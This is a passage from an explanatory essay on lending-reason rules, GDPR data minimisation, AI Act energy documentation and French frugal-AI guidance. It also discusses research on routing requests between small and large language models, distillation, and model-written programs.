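In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains how this duty applies to opaque models. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. A lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to understand. If it relies on after-the-fact explanations, it must be able to check that they are accurate, which the circular warns may be impossible for less understandable models.

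The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. It did not question their content in the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and the duty remains in the Act and in Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, effective July 21, but did not change the section on these notices, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

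The same amendments removed from Regulation B a test that resembled Rudin's proposal. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the amendments.

The duty to give reasons favours models of any size whose reasons a lender can calculate exactly. A scorecard with 130 inputs would easily satisfy it. The lender need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so "age of automobile" can be a sufficient reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The duty is stricter than Rudin's proposal in one respect, because it rules out an opaque model that cannot produce accurate reasons, even if that model is the most accurate one available. In Siraj and Barbati's procedure,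 the duty would be a hard constraint, which a lender applies before comparing costs.

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This gives an organisation a reason to prefer a rule that uses three facts about a person over one that uses 130, if the two work equally well. The requirement covers only personal data, so it does not limit the use of invented tables like those used to train TabPFN. The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by machines, but Rudin complains that it calls only for an explanation, without making clear whether the explanation must be accurate.

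The EU's AI Act addresses energy use mainly through Annex XI, which requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025 and has been enforceable by the Commission since August 2026, though most free and open-source models are exempt. It doesn't limit how much energy a model may use. Providers must show the documentation to regulators on request, but the Act's separate list of information they must give business customers doesn't include energy use. A hospital comparing two models therefore can't rely on the Act to find out which uses less energy.

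*General framework for frugal AI* (2024), a voluntary specification from the French standards body AFNOR, favours smaller models more directly. It covers AI systems from planning to retirement and describes frugality as reducing the need for energy and materials, partly by "redefining usage or performance requirements". The four rules above take the goal as given, but someone following this framework would also consider whether a service that aims for 99% accuracy could manage with 95%. Lowering the goal lets smaller models qualify and may show that the service doesn't need AI.

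More than a hundred people from companies, universities, government and campaign groups helped write the specification, according to Greentech Innovation's *Digital ecological footprint*. Companies can use it to advertise their services as frugal, and customers can use it to check those claims. Ecolab, a unit of the environment ministry, followed up with its *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence Within Your Organisation* (2025), which lists 15 good practices that each organisation may adapt. This flexibility makes the list easy to adopt, but it also lets an organisation drop whichever practice it would find most burdensome.

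### Using both kinds of model

People can sometimes use both a small and a large model, routing easy requests to the small one and hard requests to the large one. Nowak (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Routing*, tested this on 500 business requests. A very small language model, GPT-5-nano, scored each request on seven criteria, such as the accuracy it required and the harm an error would do. A weighted sum of the scores determined whether the request went to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-5, with a "risk veto" to stop low cost from outweighing serious business risk. The answers were good enough for 94.4% of requests, compared with 94.6% when GPT-5 answered everything and 86.8% when GPT-4o-mini did. Routing cost 37.4% less than always using GPT-5.

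The loss of quality amounts to one request in 500, although a language model did the judging. A fair test of a router is whether it beats a random choice between the same two models at the same cost. Even if GPT-4o-mini were free, a random router would have to send it 37.4% of requests to save as much money, and would then give good enough answers to about

94.6 − 0.374 × (94.6 − 86.8) ≈ 91.7%

of requests. Nowak's router did better than that by nearly three percentage points.

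Commercial routers have not passed a similar test. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at equal cost, and some did more than 10 percentage points worse. The routers hardly responded to a question's difficulty. Many sent nearly all questions of one type to the same model. In several settings, they favoured the cheaper models for questions that needed long answers, although such questions tend to be harder.

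Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of judging routers, by average accuracy for the money spent. A strong model helps most with moderately hard questions. It might have a 73% chance of answering one correctly, compared with 27% for a weak model, but on a much harder question the chances might be 5% and 1%. A router designed to maximize average accuracy therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. That may suit a company answering routine emails, but a hospital may care most about its hardest cases, and should pass them to a doctor if both models are likely to fail. Wang and colleagues also built a router that responds to difficulty, and it was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. They think a router adds little once someone has picked two good models.

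Routing can save money even when the small model often fails. Suppose a request costs 1 unit on the large model and 0.1 on the small one, sorting it costs 0.02, and the router sends 60% of requests to the small model. If a share *m* of those fail and have to go to the large model after all, the average cost is

0.02 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6*m* = 0.48 + 0.6*m*

which stays below 1 until *m* reaches 87%. But this assumes that someone notices every failure. A failure that nobody notices costs the company nothing extra at first, and leaves a customer with a wrong answer.

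Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs. A hospital could have a large model label 10,000 sets of notes, correct a sample of the labels, and train a small model on them to label notes on the hospital's own computer. The small model is understandable only if the hospital chooses an understandable kind, such as a short decision tree. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations does not apply if the hospital uses the tree itself to make decisions, because the tree is then the model doctors need to understand. The hospital should judge the tree by how often it is right about patients.

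A large model can also write a small program that does the job. Rezaee distinguishes this from having the language model do the calculation itself, and concludes that specialised methods have moved to another part of the system instead of disappearing. If the program is a page of plain rules, a doctor can read it, a hospital can test it, and each use costs almost nothing. But one of Rezaee's examples is a language model that writes code to run XGBoost, which builds large collections of decision trees. Someone could read that code in a minute and still not know why the program refused a loan, because the decision depends on the trees.

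All these designs require a large model. Someone has to spend the money and energy to train it, find the data and decide who may use it, so the objections to concentrated power and to the use of people's work without permission remain. With routing, the customer also depends on the large model every day. A hospital that has a distilled model or a finished program can keep using it if the provider raises its prices or closes, but may need a large model again when changes in treatment make it out of date.
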